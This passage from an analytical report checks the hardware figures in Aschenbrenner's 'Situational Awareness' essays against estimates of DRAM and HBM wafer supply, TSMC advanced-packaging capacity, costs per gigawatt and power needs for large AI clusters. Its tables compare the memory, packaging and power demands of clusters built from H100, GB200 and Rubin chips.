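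Patel argues against using ordinary DRAM in accelerators, even though each wafer would yield three or four times as many gigabytes, because the logic die would be idle most of the time, waiting for data. Memory connects along the edges of a chip, where space is limited. One HBM4 stack can transfer about 2,500 GB a second, while DDR5, the standard server memory, would transfer 64 to 128 GB a second along the same length of edge.

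Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin needs 170,000 DRAM wafers for its memory, nearly three times the number of logic wafers. At that rate, 10 GW needs 1.7 million DRAM wafers, 20 GW needs 3.4 million and 100 GW needs 17 million. The comparison below assumes world capacity of 2 million DRAM wafers a month, or 24 million a year, which is a round working number rather than a published total.

| Cluster of Rubins | DRAM wafers | Share of 24 million a year |
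|---|---|---|
| 10 GW | 1.7 million | 7% |
| 20 GW ($1 trillion at $50 billion per GW) | 3.4 million | 14% |
| 33 GW ($1 trillion at $30 billion per GW) | 5.7 million | 24% |
| 62 GW (100 million H100e) | 10.5 million | 44% |
| 100 GW | 17 million | 71% |

If the whole industry doubled its capacity in five years, as SK Hynix plans to, the 100 GW cluster would take about 40% of the DRAM wafers made in 2030.

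Patel didn't say whether his figure covers only HBM. Rubin systems also need ordinary DRAM for their Vera processors. Chiam and colleagues give 1,536 GB for each Vera, three times as much as in the previous generation. With one Vera for every two Rubins, a gigawatt of these systems has 115 million GB of HBM and 307 million GB of ordinary DRAM.

TrendForce's shares allow a check that doesn't need a wafer total. A 100 GW cluster would need 2.6 times the HBM supplied in 2026. If that year's HBM takes 22% of the big three's DRAM wafers, the cluster's HBM would take 58%. Its 31 billion GB of processor memory would take roughly another 53%, for a total of 111%. Patel's 71% is closer to the figure for HBM alone, so he may have left out some of the processor memory. Newer factories get more bits from each wafer than the average factory does, which would lower the 111%.

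Memory will eventually compete with logic for lithography machines. Patel counts 2 million passes through an EUV machine for each gigawatt. The 3 nm wafers take 1.1 million of these, and 176,000 DRAM and 5 nm wafers take the other 0.9 million, or about five passes each. Factory space is the tighter limit for memory in 2026 and 2027, but Patel expects EUV machines to matter more later in the decade. Memory makers hope to get many more bits from each EUV pass by building DRAM cells in vertical layers. Patel expects this "3D DRAM" around 2030, probably too late to supply much of a cluster finished that year.

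### Where the extra memory could come from

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, up from 66% the year before, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia alone used 69% in 2025.

By the last quarter of 2025, the four companies' share of HBM had reached 97%. Epoch AI treats that figure with caution because it depends on how much memory Nvidia held in inventory. The annual figure is more reliable, and by that measure a new cluster could take little HBM from other kinds of buyers. An AI company that outbids another for HBM can build a bigger cluster, but this doesn't increase the total number of accelerators. Making more HBM requires new factories or wafers that would otherwise become ordinary DRAM.

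In 2026, memory makers had little financial reason to switch wafers to HBM, because they set HBM prices once a year while ordinary DRAM prices rose much faster. TrendForce found that a wafer of standard server memory began earning more than a wafer of HBM in the first quarter. Patel's rough price for ordinary DRAM is $12 per GB, about three times its earlier price. If HBM needs three times as many wafers per gigabyte, it would have to sell for $36 per GB to match ordinary DRAM's revenue per wafer. That is more than double the $15 estimated above for HBM3e. TrendForce expected HBM contract prices to rise to several times their previous level in 2027, and Micron has since reported large increases.

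AI companies can probably afford the higher HBM price. Memory was already their largest chip expense, and Epoch AI estimates that its share of component spending rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025. The HBM in a Rubin costs about $4,300 at $15 per GB and about $10,400 at $36. The increase is about 5% of the cluster's total cost per Rubin, which is $125,000 at $50 billion per gigawatt. For a 20 GW cluster, the increase comes to about $48 billion, though Nvidia could add its own margin.

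Switching enough wafers to HBM would mean making far fewer phones and PCs. Chiam and colleagues estimate that halving shipments of consumer devices would free 55.4 billion gigabits of DRAM in 2026, or 6.9 billion GB. If each gigabyte of HBM displaces three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, those wafers could make 2.3 billion GB of HBM, just enough for a 20 GW cluster. The cluster's Vera processors would need another 6.1 billion GB of ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues expected consumer shipments to fall by only 10–15%, and a 10% fall would free enough wafers to make the HBM for about 4 GW.

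By the same estimate, consumer devices use about 28% of the world's DRAM. Even if all the wafers used for that DRAM went to HBM instead, they would yield enough for only about 40 GW of Rubins, so a 100 GW cluster would need new memory factories.

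## How much advanced packaging the cluster would need

Packaging is a much smaller industry than logic when measured in wafers. TSMC could package roughly 645,000 wafers in 2025, about a sixth of the 3.83 million logic wafers shipped worldwide at 3 and 5 nm. A cluster of 10 million H100s would need about 333,000 packaging wafers, and one of 100 million would need 3.3 million. A 100 GW cluster of Rubins would need 3.6 million, which is 78–117% of what TSMC might package in 2030.

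### Packages per wafer

Epoch AI's formula for packaging wafers uses the number of packages per wafer, which is calculated below from the size of the interposer. Each interposer holds all of a package's logic dies and memory stacks, so a wafer has room for far fewer interposers than logic dies.

*AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes the H100 as a central logic die with six memory sites around it, one of which usually holds a blank piece of silicon for support. Epoch AI allows 11 by 11 mm for each stack. With three sites down each side and a die 26 mm wide, the interposer measures about 48 by 33 mm, or 1,584 mm². TechSearch International (2025) gives about 1,600 mm² for the A100's interposer, which also carries one GPU and six stacks.

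A straight grid inside the wafer's usable 294 mm circle holds 31 of these interposers (five rows of five and two rows of three). The formula used earlier for logic dies gives only 26 to 28, but it is unreliable for such large pieces. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports yields above 98%, which would leave about 30 good H100s per wafer.

Chip designers measure interposers in reticles. One reticle is the area of a single exposure, about 830 mm² in practice, which also limits the size of a logic die. TSMC makes bigger interposers by joining several exposures. TSMC's *CoWoS®* lists a maximum of 3.3 reticles for CoWoS-S, the version with a full silicon interposer. Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, which replaces most of the silicon with an organic wiring layer and keeps small silicon bridges where the wiring is densest.

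Yole Group's *Fan-out Panel Level Packaging* (2025) gives the area of the GB200's package as 2,740 mm². If the package is roughly square, 16 fit on a wafer, and 15 are usable at a 95% yield. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts packaging at $1,100 per B200, and Epoch AI prices a CoWoS-L wafer at $17,000, which together imply a similar 15.5 packages per wafer. Yields may have been much lower at first, since an earlier Epoch AI model used a range of 65% to 95%.

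The size of Rubin's interposer is harder to estimate. Rubin carries two large dies and eight memory stacks, like Blackwell, plus some chiplets, so its interposer is presumably larger than 3.3 reticles. Li (2026), in *Chips*, reports that TSMC is mass-producing packages of 5.5 reticles. Nine square interposers of that size fit on a wafer.

A forecast from the bank UBS falls within this range. According to 环球网's *瑞银报告:英伟达 2026 年 CoWoS 晶圆需求同比涨 40% 台积电产能难满足*, UBS expected Nvidia to need 678,000 packaging wafers in 2026 for about 7.4 million GPUs, or 11 per wafer. That total includes both Blackwells and Rubins, and if half the GPUs were Blackwells at 15 per wafer, the Rubins would come to only about 9 per wafer. But UBS may be counting too many wafers. Its growth rate implies that Nvidia used about 485,000 in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 377,000. Including Blackwells would make 11 too high for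 Rubins, while overcounting wafers would make it too low, so the tables below use 11.

| Accelerator | Interposer area | Whole interposers per wafer | Good packages per wafer | 16-bit H100e per packaging wafer | 8-bit H100e per packaging wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | ~1,600 mm² | 31 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| GB200 | ~2,740 mm² | 16 | 15 | 38 | 38 |
| Rubin | 2,740–4,570 mm² | 9–16 | ~11 | 44 | 97 |

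A packaging wafer holds about a third as many Rubins as H100s, but together those Rubins do about one and a half times as much 16-bit computing as the H100s would.

### Packaging wafers for each cluster

The next table uses these rates to convert the accelerator counts under the count, power and cost readings into thousands of packaging wafers.

| Accelerator | 2028, by count | 2028, by power | 2028, by cost | 2030, by count | 2030, by power | 2030, by cost |
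|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 333 | 243 | 146–243 | 3,330 | 2,430 | 487–811 |
| GB200 | 264 | 357 | 214–357 | 2,640 | 3,570 | 713–1,190 |
| Rubin | 225 | 364 | 218–364 | 2,250 | 3,640 | 727–1,210 |

A cluster built with Rubins instead of H100s would need a third fewer packaging wafers for the same amount of computing, but 50% more for the same amount of electrical power. With only 9 Rubins per wafer, the 100 GW cluster would need 4.4 million wafers.

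That cluster's main logic dies would take 2.3 million logic wafers, fewer than the packaging wafers its accelerators would need. The totals also leave out networking chips, some of which use CoWoS.

### TSMC's packaging capacity

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity. Epoch AI relies on analysts' year-end estimates through 2025, and the later figures come from supply-chain reports.

According to equipment makers cited in 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), TSMC had planned to reach a CoWoS capacity of 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 but would instead pass 130,000. They put the 2027 target at about 200,000, which they considered a minimum, and optimists expected 240,000–260,000 by the end of that year. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, attributes the 200,000 figure to "market chatter". Both articles draw on the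 same Taiwanese newspaper, so they count as one source. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), based on a different Taiwanese outlet, also gives 130,000 for the end of 2026 and reports a plan for 260,000 by 2028.

When capacity is growing, a year-end rate overstates the year's output. TSMC ended 2025 at about 70,000 wafers a month, or 840,000 a year, but it had started the year at little more than half that rate. The last column below assumes steady growth between year-ends, as Epoch AI does, and uses the midpoint of each range.

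| End of year | Wafers a month | Basis | Year-end rate over 12 months | Output for the year (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Analysts' estimates | 174,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Analysts' estimates | 450,000 | 312,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Analysts' estimates | 840,000 | 645,000 |
| 2026 | 130,000 | Supply-chain reports | 1.56 million | 1.2 million |
| 2027 | 200,000 or more | Supply-chain reports | 2.4 million | 2.0 million |
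| 2028 | 260,000 | Supply-chain report | 3.12 million | 2.8 million |

Forecasts have tended to be too low. Epoch AI's range for the end of 2026 was 90,000–110,000. In April 2026, Morgan Stanley expected 160,000–170,000 by 2027, according to Longport's *Morgan Stanley*. Within three months, suppliers were treating 200,000 as the minimum.

### Each cluster's share of packaging output

No capacity figure exists for 2030. The low case assumes TSMC's capacity stays at 260,000 wafers a month after 2028, or 3.1 million a year. The high case assumes it keeps growing 30% a year, the rate expected during 2028, which gives 4.7 million wafers in 2030.

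| Cluster | Share of 2025 output | Share of 2026 output | Share in the cluster's year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million H100s | 52% | 28% | 12% |
| 2028 Rubins, by count | 35% | 19% | 8% |
| 2028 Rubins, by power | 56% | 30% | 13% |
| 2028 Rubins, by cost | 34–56% | 18–30% | 8–13% |
| 100 million H100s | 517% | 278% | 71–107% |
| 2030 Rubins, by count | 348% | 187% | 48–72% |
| 2030 Rubins, by power | 564% | 303% | 78–117% |
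| 2030 Rubins, by cost | 113–188% | 61–101% | 16–39% |

Advanced packaging looks at least as constrained as logic for the 100 GW cluster, which would take 56–82% of leading-edge logic wafers in 2030. The trillion-dollar version is feasible and would take 16–39% of that year's advanced packaging.

Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) forecasts that companies will ship over 130 million accelerators with advanced packaging in the next five years. The 100 GW cluster's 40 million Rubins would be almost a third of that total, and the number a trillion dollars would buy would be 6–10%.

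### Whether packaging has been easy to expand

Aschenbrenner expected packaging to be comparatively "easy" to scale, and so far he has been right about the speed. Capacity rose about ninefold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2026 and nearly doubled in each of the last two years, faster than the 53% growth in leading-edge logic shipments in 2025.

TSMC can expand packaging faster than logic production partly because the equipment arrives sooner. Chen gives lead times of at least seven to nine months for packaging equipment, while a logic factory takes two to three years to build. DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026) reports that crews were working around the clock on almost all of TSMC's new plants. TSMC also had unfilled space in a packaging plant that had just opened in 2023. Patel and colleagues wrote that year that the plant could eventually handle up to a million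 wafers a year across CoWoS and other processes.

Packaging is also cheap. Epoch AI estimates that it made up $8.3 billion of the $52.1 billion that the four largest AI chip designers spent on components in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes a possible rise that would add about $310 to the cost of a Rubin, if a wafer costs $17,000 and holds 11 of them. That is about 0.25% of the $125,000 per Rubin that a buyer would pay for a complete cluster.

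But packaging had no spare capacity when the boom began. In 2023, TSMC's 5 nm lines ran below 70% of capacity because demand for phones and PCs was weak. Nvidia could easily get logic wafers, and TSMC stored them until it had room to package them.

The shortage lasted until early 2025 and then eased. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share then fell to 83–86% for the rest of 2025, ending at 84%, even though they were making more chips. Capacity grew faster than their demand, as we would expect if packaging were easy to expand.

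According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, the other 16% includes capacity used by chip designers it doesn't track, as well as unused capacity and errors in its own model. It treats the annual figure, 87% for 2025, as more reliable. Another Epoch AI analysis puts the four companies above 90%, but it covers an earlier production window, when there was less capacity. Any spare capacity may also have been the wrong kind, since CoWoS-S chips were piling up in mid-2025 while the CoWoS-L that Blackwell uses was still scarce.

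Advanced packaging was in short supply again in 2026. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that shortages continued late in the third quarter. Capacity was nearly doubling that year, so the shortage mostly reflected fast-growing demand. TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm wafers were also in short supply, and a customer with more packaging would soon have run out of logic dies or memory.

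Packaging capacity will have to keep growing to meet the essays' totals. The 100 million H100e that Aschenbrenner expected the world to ship in 2028 would need 2.2 million packaging wafers if built as Rubins, which TSMC's reported plans would cover. Four hundred million H100e in 2030, one reading of his "many 100s of millions", would need 9 million wafers, about twice the high case.

Other companies can supply some of the difference. In July 2025 Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to need 595,000 packaging wafers in 2026 and to get 510,000 from TSMC, according to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). Intel has a rival process, EMIB-T, that puts small silicon bridges in the package substrate and needs no interposer. Ahmad, DC and colleagues consider it the most credible alternative for large accelerators and expect Google to use it in a future chip (*EMIB-T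 Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*, 2026).

Larger packages could offset some of the growth in wafer capacity. TrendForce reports that TSMC plans interposers of 9.5 reticles in 2027 and 14 in 2028. Square pieces waste more of a round wafer as they get bigger. Four eight-reticle interposers fit on a 300 mm wafer, covering 38% of it, while nine fit on a square panel 300 mm wide, which has just 27% more area. Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* gives a higher figure of 60% wafer use for packages above eight reticles, and Intel has an incentive to emphasize the waste.

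A wafer would hold about two 14-reticle packages. Tom's Hardware reports that each could carry 24 stacked compute chiplets and 24 memory stacks. The wafer would therefore have 48 memory stacks, compared with 88 on a wafer of eleven Rubins, but it could still provide more computing because its compute chiplets are stacked.

Such packages may also arrive later than the roadmap suggests. After rumors that Rubin Ultra would have four GPU dies and 16 memory stacks, TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) reported that manufacturers were still planning for two dies.

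## Whether the essays' hardware assumptions agree with one another

The essays' hardware figures disagree most on the price and power of the 2030 cluster. At $1 trillion and 100 GW, it would cost $10 billion per gigawatt, which is a fifth of what the 2022 row implies and a third or less of the published estimates. Most of Aschenbrenner's other figures agree within a factor of about two, which is good for numbers he called rough. The larger mismatches arise because he expected computing to get cheaper but didn't expect it to need less power or silicon.

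### The price of an H100e

Only the first and last rows of the cluster table give a usable price. The 2022 cluster cost $500 million for 10,000 H100e, or $50,000 each, and the 2030 cluster costs $1 trillion for 100 million, or $10,000 each. That fivefold drop in price over eight years means 22% more computing per dollar each year. But Situational Awareness gives "something like" 35% a year as the rate that leads to a trillion dollars. The resulting cost depends on when the 35% rate starts.

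| Price per H100e | At 22% a year | At 35% a year from 2022 | At 35% a year from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 2024 | $33,400 | $27,400 | $50,000 |
| 2026 | $22,400 | $15,100 | $27,400 |
| 2028 | $15,000 | $8,300 | $15,100 |
| 2030 | $10,000 | $4,500 | $8,300 |
| Cost of 100 million H100e in 2030 | $1 trillion | $0.45 trillion | $0.83 trillion |

Starting in 2024 is the more generous reading, and probably the right one. One of Aschenbrenner's two ways of reaching $50,000 uses the price of an H100, a chip that came too late for the GPT-4 cluster, so the figure is closer to a 2024 price than a 2022 one. He published the essays in June 2024, about five and a half years before the start of 2030. At 35% a year, that gives a 5.2-fold improvement and a price of $0.96 trillion. He also expected developers to pay for new power plants, which would add about $100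 billion at his price for gas plants.

But his notes on individual chips support the lower rate. He thought the H100 offered perhaps 1.5 times as much computing per dollar as the A100, if 8-bit arithmetic counts, and the B100 about 1.5 times as much as the H100. Four two-year generations at that rate would multiply computing per dollar by 5.1, reducing the cost of a $5 trillion cluster to $0.99 trillion. He also read the data for the past decade as showing less than a tenfold gain, or under 26% a year, whereas 35% a year would have produced a twentyfold gain, and he expected progress to slow.

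Computing per dollar has since improved faster than either rate. Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Almost all the gain came after mid-2024, when buyers switched to Blackwell. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the number format, so its measure counts 4-bit speed, which a 16-bit H100e leaves out. On this measure, the GB300 gets a third more performance per dollar than the GB200, although both run equally fast on 16-bit numbers.

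Aschenbrenner gave a firmer price for 2028 in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released on the same day as the essays. He put the 10 GW cluster at "a couple of hundred billion", or about $20,000 per H100e. That price would have to halve in two years to reach $10,000 in 2030.

### Three constants in the investment table

The investment, electricity and logic wafer figures in the table of world investment are nearly one series multiplied by three constants. Dividing investment by $20,000 per H100e, dividing electricity by 1 kW per H100e, or multiplying logic wafers by 35 H100e per wafer gives nearly the same number of chips. US electricity production averages 485 GW over a year, and TSMC's capacity in the essays, excluding 7 nm, is 3.0 million wafers a year.

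| Year | Shipments from investment, at $20,000 each | Shipments from electricity, at 1 kW each | Shipments from wafers, at 35 per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7.5 million | 5–10 million | 5–11 million |
| 2026 | 25 million | 24 million | 26 million |
| 2028 | 100 million | 97 million | 105 million |
| 2030 | 400 million | 485 million | 420 million |

The columns agree well, even though "Situational Awareness" describes some of them loosely. They imply that "many 100s of millions" means 400–485 million. The calculations below use 420 million.

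But the constants stay fixed for six years. If buyers got 35% more computing per dollar each year, the 2024 price of $20,000 per H100e would fall to $6,000 by 2028, and $2 trillion would buy about 330 million H100e instead of 100 million. By 2030 the price would be $3,300, and that year's $8 trillion would buy 2.4 billion H100e, nearly six times the limit in the wafer column.

The best defense of the table is that most of it doesn't depend on the H100e column. If computing per dollar, per watt and per wafer all improve at the same rate, $2 trillion in 2028 still buys 100 GW and 3 million wafers, and only the number of H100e is too low. The electricity and wafer columns hold as long as the cost of a gigawatt and the number of wafers per gigawatt stay constant.

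On that reading, a gigawatt costs $20 billion throughout the table. Published estimates are higher, at $30–50 billion, and at those prices $2 trillion would buy 40–67 GW. In his August 2026 interview, Dylan Patel expected more than $2 trillion of AI investment and roughly 70 GW of new capacity in 2028, which works out at $29 billion or more per gigawatt. Some of that money will pay for sites and turbines that come into use later, so the cost of that year's new capacity alone is hard to determine.

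The two tables disagree more clearly in 2030, when an H100e costs $10,000 in the cluster table and about $19,000 in the investment table. At the higher price, the 100 GW cluster would cost $1.9 trillion. Aschenbrenner wrote "$1T+", which probably allows for that figure.

### Why a trillion dollars and 100 GW come apart

The cost of a gigawatt depends on two rates of progress. If computing per dollar improves, each H100e costs less. If computing per watt improves, more H100e fit into a gigawatt. So the cost per gigawatt changes each year by this factor:

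Change in cost per watt = (1 + gain in computing per watt) ÷ (1 + gain in computing per dollar)

When compute per dollar and compute per watt improve at the same rate, the cost of a gigawatt stays the same. Aschenbrenner assumed that compute per dollar improves 35% a year and compute per watt doesn't improve, which makes a gigawatt 26% cheaper every year.

The next table keeps his 35% annual gain per dollar and changes only the gain per watt. Every row starts from his 2024 figures of $50,000 and 1 kW per H100e, so a trillion dollars buys 121 million H100e in 2030 in each case.

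| Yearly gain in computing per watt | Power drawn by a $1 trillion cluster in 2030 | Cost of a 100 GW cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, as in the essays | 121 GW | $0.8 trillion |
| 26% | 30 GW | $3.3 trillion |
| 35% | 20 GW | $5.0 trillion |
| 40% | 16 GW | $6.2 trillion |

The 26% comes from an older analysis by Epoch AI, which found that the energy efficiency of machine-learning GPUs doubled every 3.0 years and their computing per dollar every 2.1 years. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), published a few months after the essays, gives the higher figure of 40%. From Nvidia's H100 to its Rubin, about four years apart, all-in computing per watt rose by roughly 22% a year on 16-bit arithmetic, which is below that range, and 49% a year on 8-bit, which is above it.

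Aschenbrenner had reasons for leaving out efficiency gains. He expected gains per watt to become small once chips reached the lowest usable precision and only slow manufacturing improvements remained. Cooling, networking and storage used about half the power in the H100 estimate, and better chips don't automatically reduce that share of the power. His 1 kW figure also allowed for some progress, but he applied it to every row, including 2022, so it lowers the whole column but shows no improvement from the first cluster to the last.

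The argument about precision applies to cost as well. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers gives more computing from the same silicon, electricity and money. If those gains are nearly over, growth in computing per dollar should slow along with growth in computing per watt. He expected growth in computing per dollar to slow, but his 35% figure is higher than his own estimate of past growth.

Wafers have the same problem. At 35 H100e per wafer, a fivefold fall in price cuts a developer's cluster spending per logic wafer from $1.75 million in 2022 to $350,000 in 2030. The 2030 buyer gets the same area of silicon, with the same power supply and cooling, for a fifth of the money.

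### Whether lower chip margins could close the gap

A cut in Nvidia's profit margin could still make that possible. Nvidia charges far more for a GPU than it costs to produce, so a lower margin would reduce the price of an H100e without changing the power or wafers behind it. Aschenbrenner named "margin compression" as one of the factors improving computing per dollar. He thought the surprisingly cheap B100 was already an example, and he suspected that Nvidia wanted to crush its competition.

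Cheaper chips alone would not lower the cost enough, because chips are too small a part of the total. Aschenbrenner put GPUs at about half the cost of a cluster, or $25,000 of the $50,000 per H100e, so even with free GPUs an H100e would still cost $25,000. He estimated that Nvidia receives a bit over 60% of the money once its networking equipment is included, so making that equipment free too would only bring the price to a little under $20,000. Most of the rest pays for the site, which a developer has to size according to its power. At Asterisk's allowance of $10 billion per gigawatt, the building and its equipment alone would use up the whole 2030 budget.

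Developers can save money by avoiding Nvidia's margin, as Google and Amazon do, but they can make that saving only once. Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. By that measure, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. Amazon's Trainium2 delivers 4.4 times as much, and Nvidia's GB300 2.3 times. Applying Google's ratio to the $25,000 of GPUs in Aschenbrenner's estimate lowers the chip cost to about $4,300 and the price of an H100e to $29,000. A hundred million of them would cost $2.9 trillion.

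The H100 itself is a cleaner test, since its silicon and power didn't change while it was on sale. According to Epoch AI, its price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, or about 7% a year before inflation. If everything in a cluster got cheaper at that rate from 2022, an H100e would cost $28,000 in 2030.

Aschenbrenner also saw that margins might instead rise, because GPUs "might also get more expensive as they become massively constrained". In March 2026, Dylan Patel described this happening to rental prices. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to deploy over five years. If its rent had tracked the performance of newer chips, it would have fallen from $2 an hour in 2024 to about $1 in 2026. Instead, AI laboratories were signing two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour. The supply of new chips was too small to displace old ones, and better AI models had made each H100 more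 useful.

A developer that owns its cluster doesn't pay rent, but high rents allow suppliers to charge more for new equipment. Patel thought Nvidia and the memory makers were best placed to raise prices, while TSMC was holding its prices steady. By August, he put the yearly price of computing at $10–15 million per megawatt and rising. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt if they wanted 70% or more of the new capacity in 2028. A single cluster as large as those in the essays would add to the scarcity, so its owner could hardly count on suppliers accepting lower margins.

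### Electricity for one year's chips, or for all of them

The electricity column of the investment table has a different fault. It counts the power for chips shipped in one year, as the match with 1 kW per H100e shows: 100 million H100e draw 100 GW, which is 21% of average US production, and the table gives 20% for 2028. Chips from earlier years will still be running, however. If shipments grow by a factor g each year and every chip stays in use, the installed stock at the end of a year is larger than that year's shipments by a factor of:

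g ÷ (g − 1)

With yearly doubling, g is 2 and the result is also 2. The world would have about 200 million H100e at the end of 2028, drawing 200 GW, or about 40% of US electricity production. For 2030, the share would be 200% instead of 100%. Scrapping chips after five years would hardly change the total, because the last five years of shipments make up 97% of it.

The correction is smaller for a whole year's consumption, because chips that arrive in December use little electricity before January. The average load during 2028 would be about 144 GW, or 30% of US production. The column also makes sense if it means the new supply that each year's chips require, which would be another 100 GW in 2028, whatever was already running. But Aschenbrenner labelled it simply as power and compared it with total US generation.

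Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the world's AI data centers at about 30 GW in late 2025. Dylan Patel expects another 30 GW in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and roughly 70 GW in 2028. The total at the end of 2028 would be 180 GW, or 2.6 times the capacity added that year. The ratio would be 2 if total capacity doubled every year, but he expects slower growth. At full load, the data centers would use the equivalent of 37% of average US electricity production, close to the corrected figure for the essays.

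The correction helps Aschenbrenner's case that power is a tighter limit than chips, because wafer factories only have to supply each year's new chips, while power plants have to supply every chip still in use. In the original table, AI's 2028 wafer demand as a share of TSMC's 2024 output is about five times its share of US electricity. Counting installed chips reduces that to about two and a half times. Wafers still look scarcer by this comparison, but the rest of his argument, about slow permits and a stagnant grid, has a smaller difference to overcome.

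### Ten new factories or dozens

Aschenbrenner's figures of 100,000 wafers a month and 35 H100s per wafer imply that one factory makes 42 million H100e a year. Ten factories, which would cost $200 billion at his price of $20 billion each, could therefore make the 420 million he needed for 2030. Yet he expected TSMC to build "dozens", and two dozen would make about a billion H100e a year.

His figures for TSMC's growth also imply ten new factories. TSMC's revenue previously doubled in five years. Expanding twice as fast could mean doubling every two and a half years, which gives 5.3 times the capacity after six years, or raising the yearly growth rate from 15% to 30%, which gives 4.8 times. In 2030, AI would need four times the 2024 capacity, and phones, PCs and everything else would need about as much as they used in 2024, for a total of nearly five times the 2024 capacity. Raising output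 from 3.0 million wafers a year to 15 million takes ten new factories.

So the growth rate agrees with the demand, and the word "dozens" is out of line with both. (Revenue is a generous measure, since TSMC has raised its prices and wafer output has grown more slowly. Even the faster of the two forecasts above has the whole world making only 10.8 million leading-edge wafers in 2030.)

A few things could justify the larger number:

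- An AI system also needs logic wafers for its processors and networking. At Dylan Patel's rate of 61,000 logic wafers per gigawatt, 420 GW of new systems would take 26 million wafers a year, or the output of 21 factories.
- Memory would need far more factories than logic. At 170,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt, 420 GW takes 71 million a year, or 60 factories of the same size. Aschenbrenner listed memory separately, however, and wrote that TSMC itself would build dozens.
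- TSMC builds its factories in phases. If each had four phases, ten factories would mean forty construction projects.

The first is the most convincing, but it wasn't his calculation. It depends on systems like Rubin's, and Rubin also provides about twice as much 16-bit computing per wafer of main dies. For a fixed amount of computing, counted in H100e, that efficiency would save more wafers than the other chips use. This wouldn't apply if TSMC was supplying a given number of gigawatts instead.

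Aschenbrenner's estimate that all the new factories would cost "over $1T" holds up better than his estimate of how many would be needed. In the August interview, Dwarkesh Patel used SemiAnalysis's factory model to estimate that equipment for a gigawatt of chips a year costs $3–4 billion, and he rounded this up to $6 billion to include buildings. At that price, capacity for 420 GW a year would cost $2.5 trillion. At Aschenbrenner's cost per factory, logic would account for only about $1 billion of the $6 billion, so he was probably right to expect a large part of the spending to go to things other than logic.

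### The largest cluster's share of shipments

The largest cluster grows 3.2-fold a year in one table, while world shipments double each year in the other, so the cluster's size relative to annual shipments rises by 58% a year.

| Year | Largest cluster (H100e) | World shipments in the year (H100e) | Cluster as a share of shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | 5–10 million | 1–2% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 25 million | 4% |
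| 2028 | 10 million | 100 million | 10% |
| 2030 | 100 million | 420 million | 24% |

The two trends don't conflict before 2030, when the tables end. If both continued, the largest cluster would equal the whole world's yearly chip shipments around 2033. It could keep growing for another year or two by using chips from earlier years, but after that the two trends couldn't both continue.

Some evidence supports the consolidation Aschenbrenner expected among AI laboratories. Dylan Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together are taking about 30% of the computing capacity added in 2026 and will take 40–50% in 2027. If they split the 2027 share evenly, each would have 20–25% of that year's additions, about the share the 2030 cluster needs.

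But those shares include the chips that serve customers. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner expected inference to take a strong majority of GPUs, citing Meta, which had only about 45,000 of its 350,000 H100s in its largest training clusters. If inference took 60% of shipments in 2030, training would get 168 million H100e. One cluster of 100 million would then leave 68 million for all other developers, which isn't much for the "multiple players with giant clusters" he also mentioned.

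Counting all installed chips removes most of the difficulty. With 840 million H100e in use at the end of 2030, the largest cluster would be 12% of the total, and a 40% share for training would be enough for three of that size. These clusters would be partly made up of older chips, and no owner could have bought a whole one in a single year.

### The disagreements by size

The sizes below compare the two figures in each pair. When one figure is a price per gigawatt, the other is the published range of $30–50 billion.

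| Figures that disagree | Size of the disagreement |
|---|---|
| 35% more computing per dollar a year, against about $20,000 per H100e throughout the investment table | 3.3 times by 2028, nearly 6 times by 2030 |
| $1 trillion, against 100 GW | 3–5 times |
| Dozens of factories, against ten | At least 2.4 times |
| 35% a year, against the price in the cluster table | 2.2 times from 2022, 1.2 times from 2024 |
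| Electricity for a year's shipments, against electricity for all chips | 2 times at year-end, 1.4 times on average over the year |
| Price of an H100e in 2030, cluster table against investment table | 1.9 times |
| Growth of the largest cluster, against growth of shipments | None until about 2033 |

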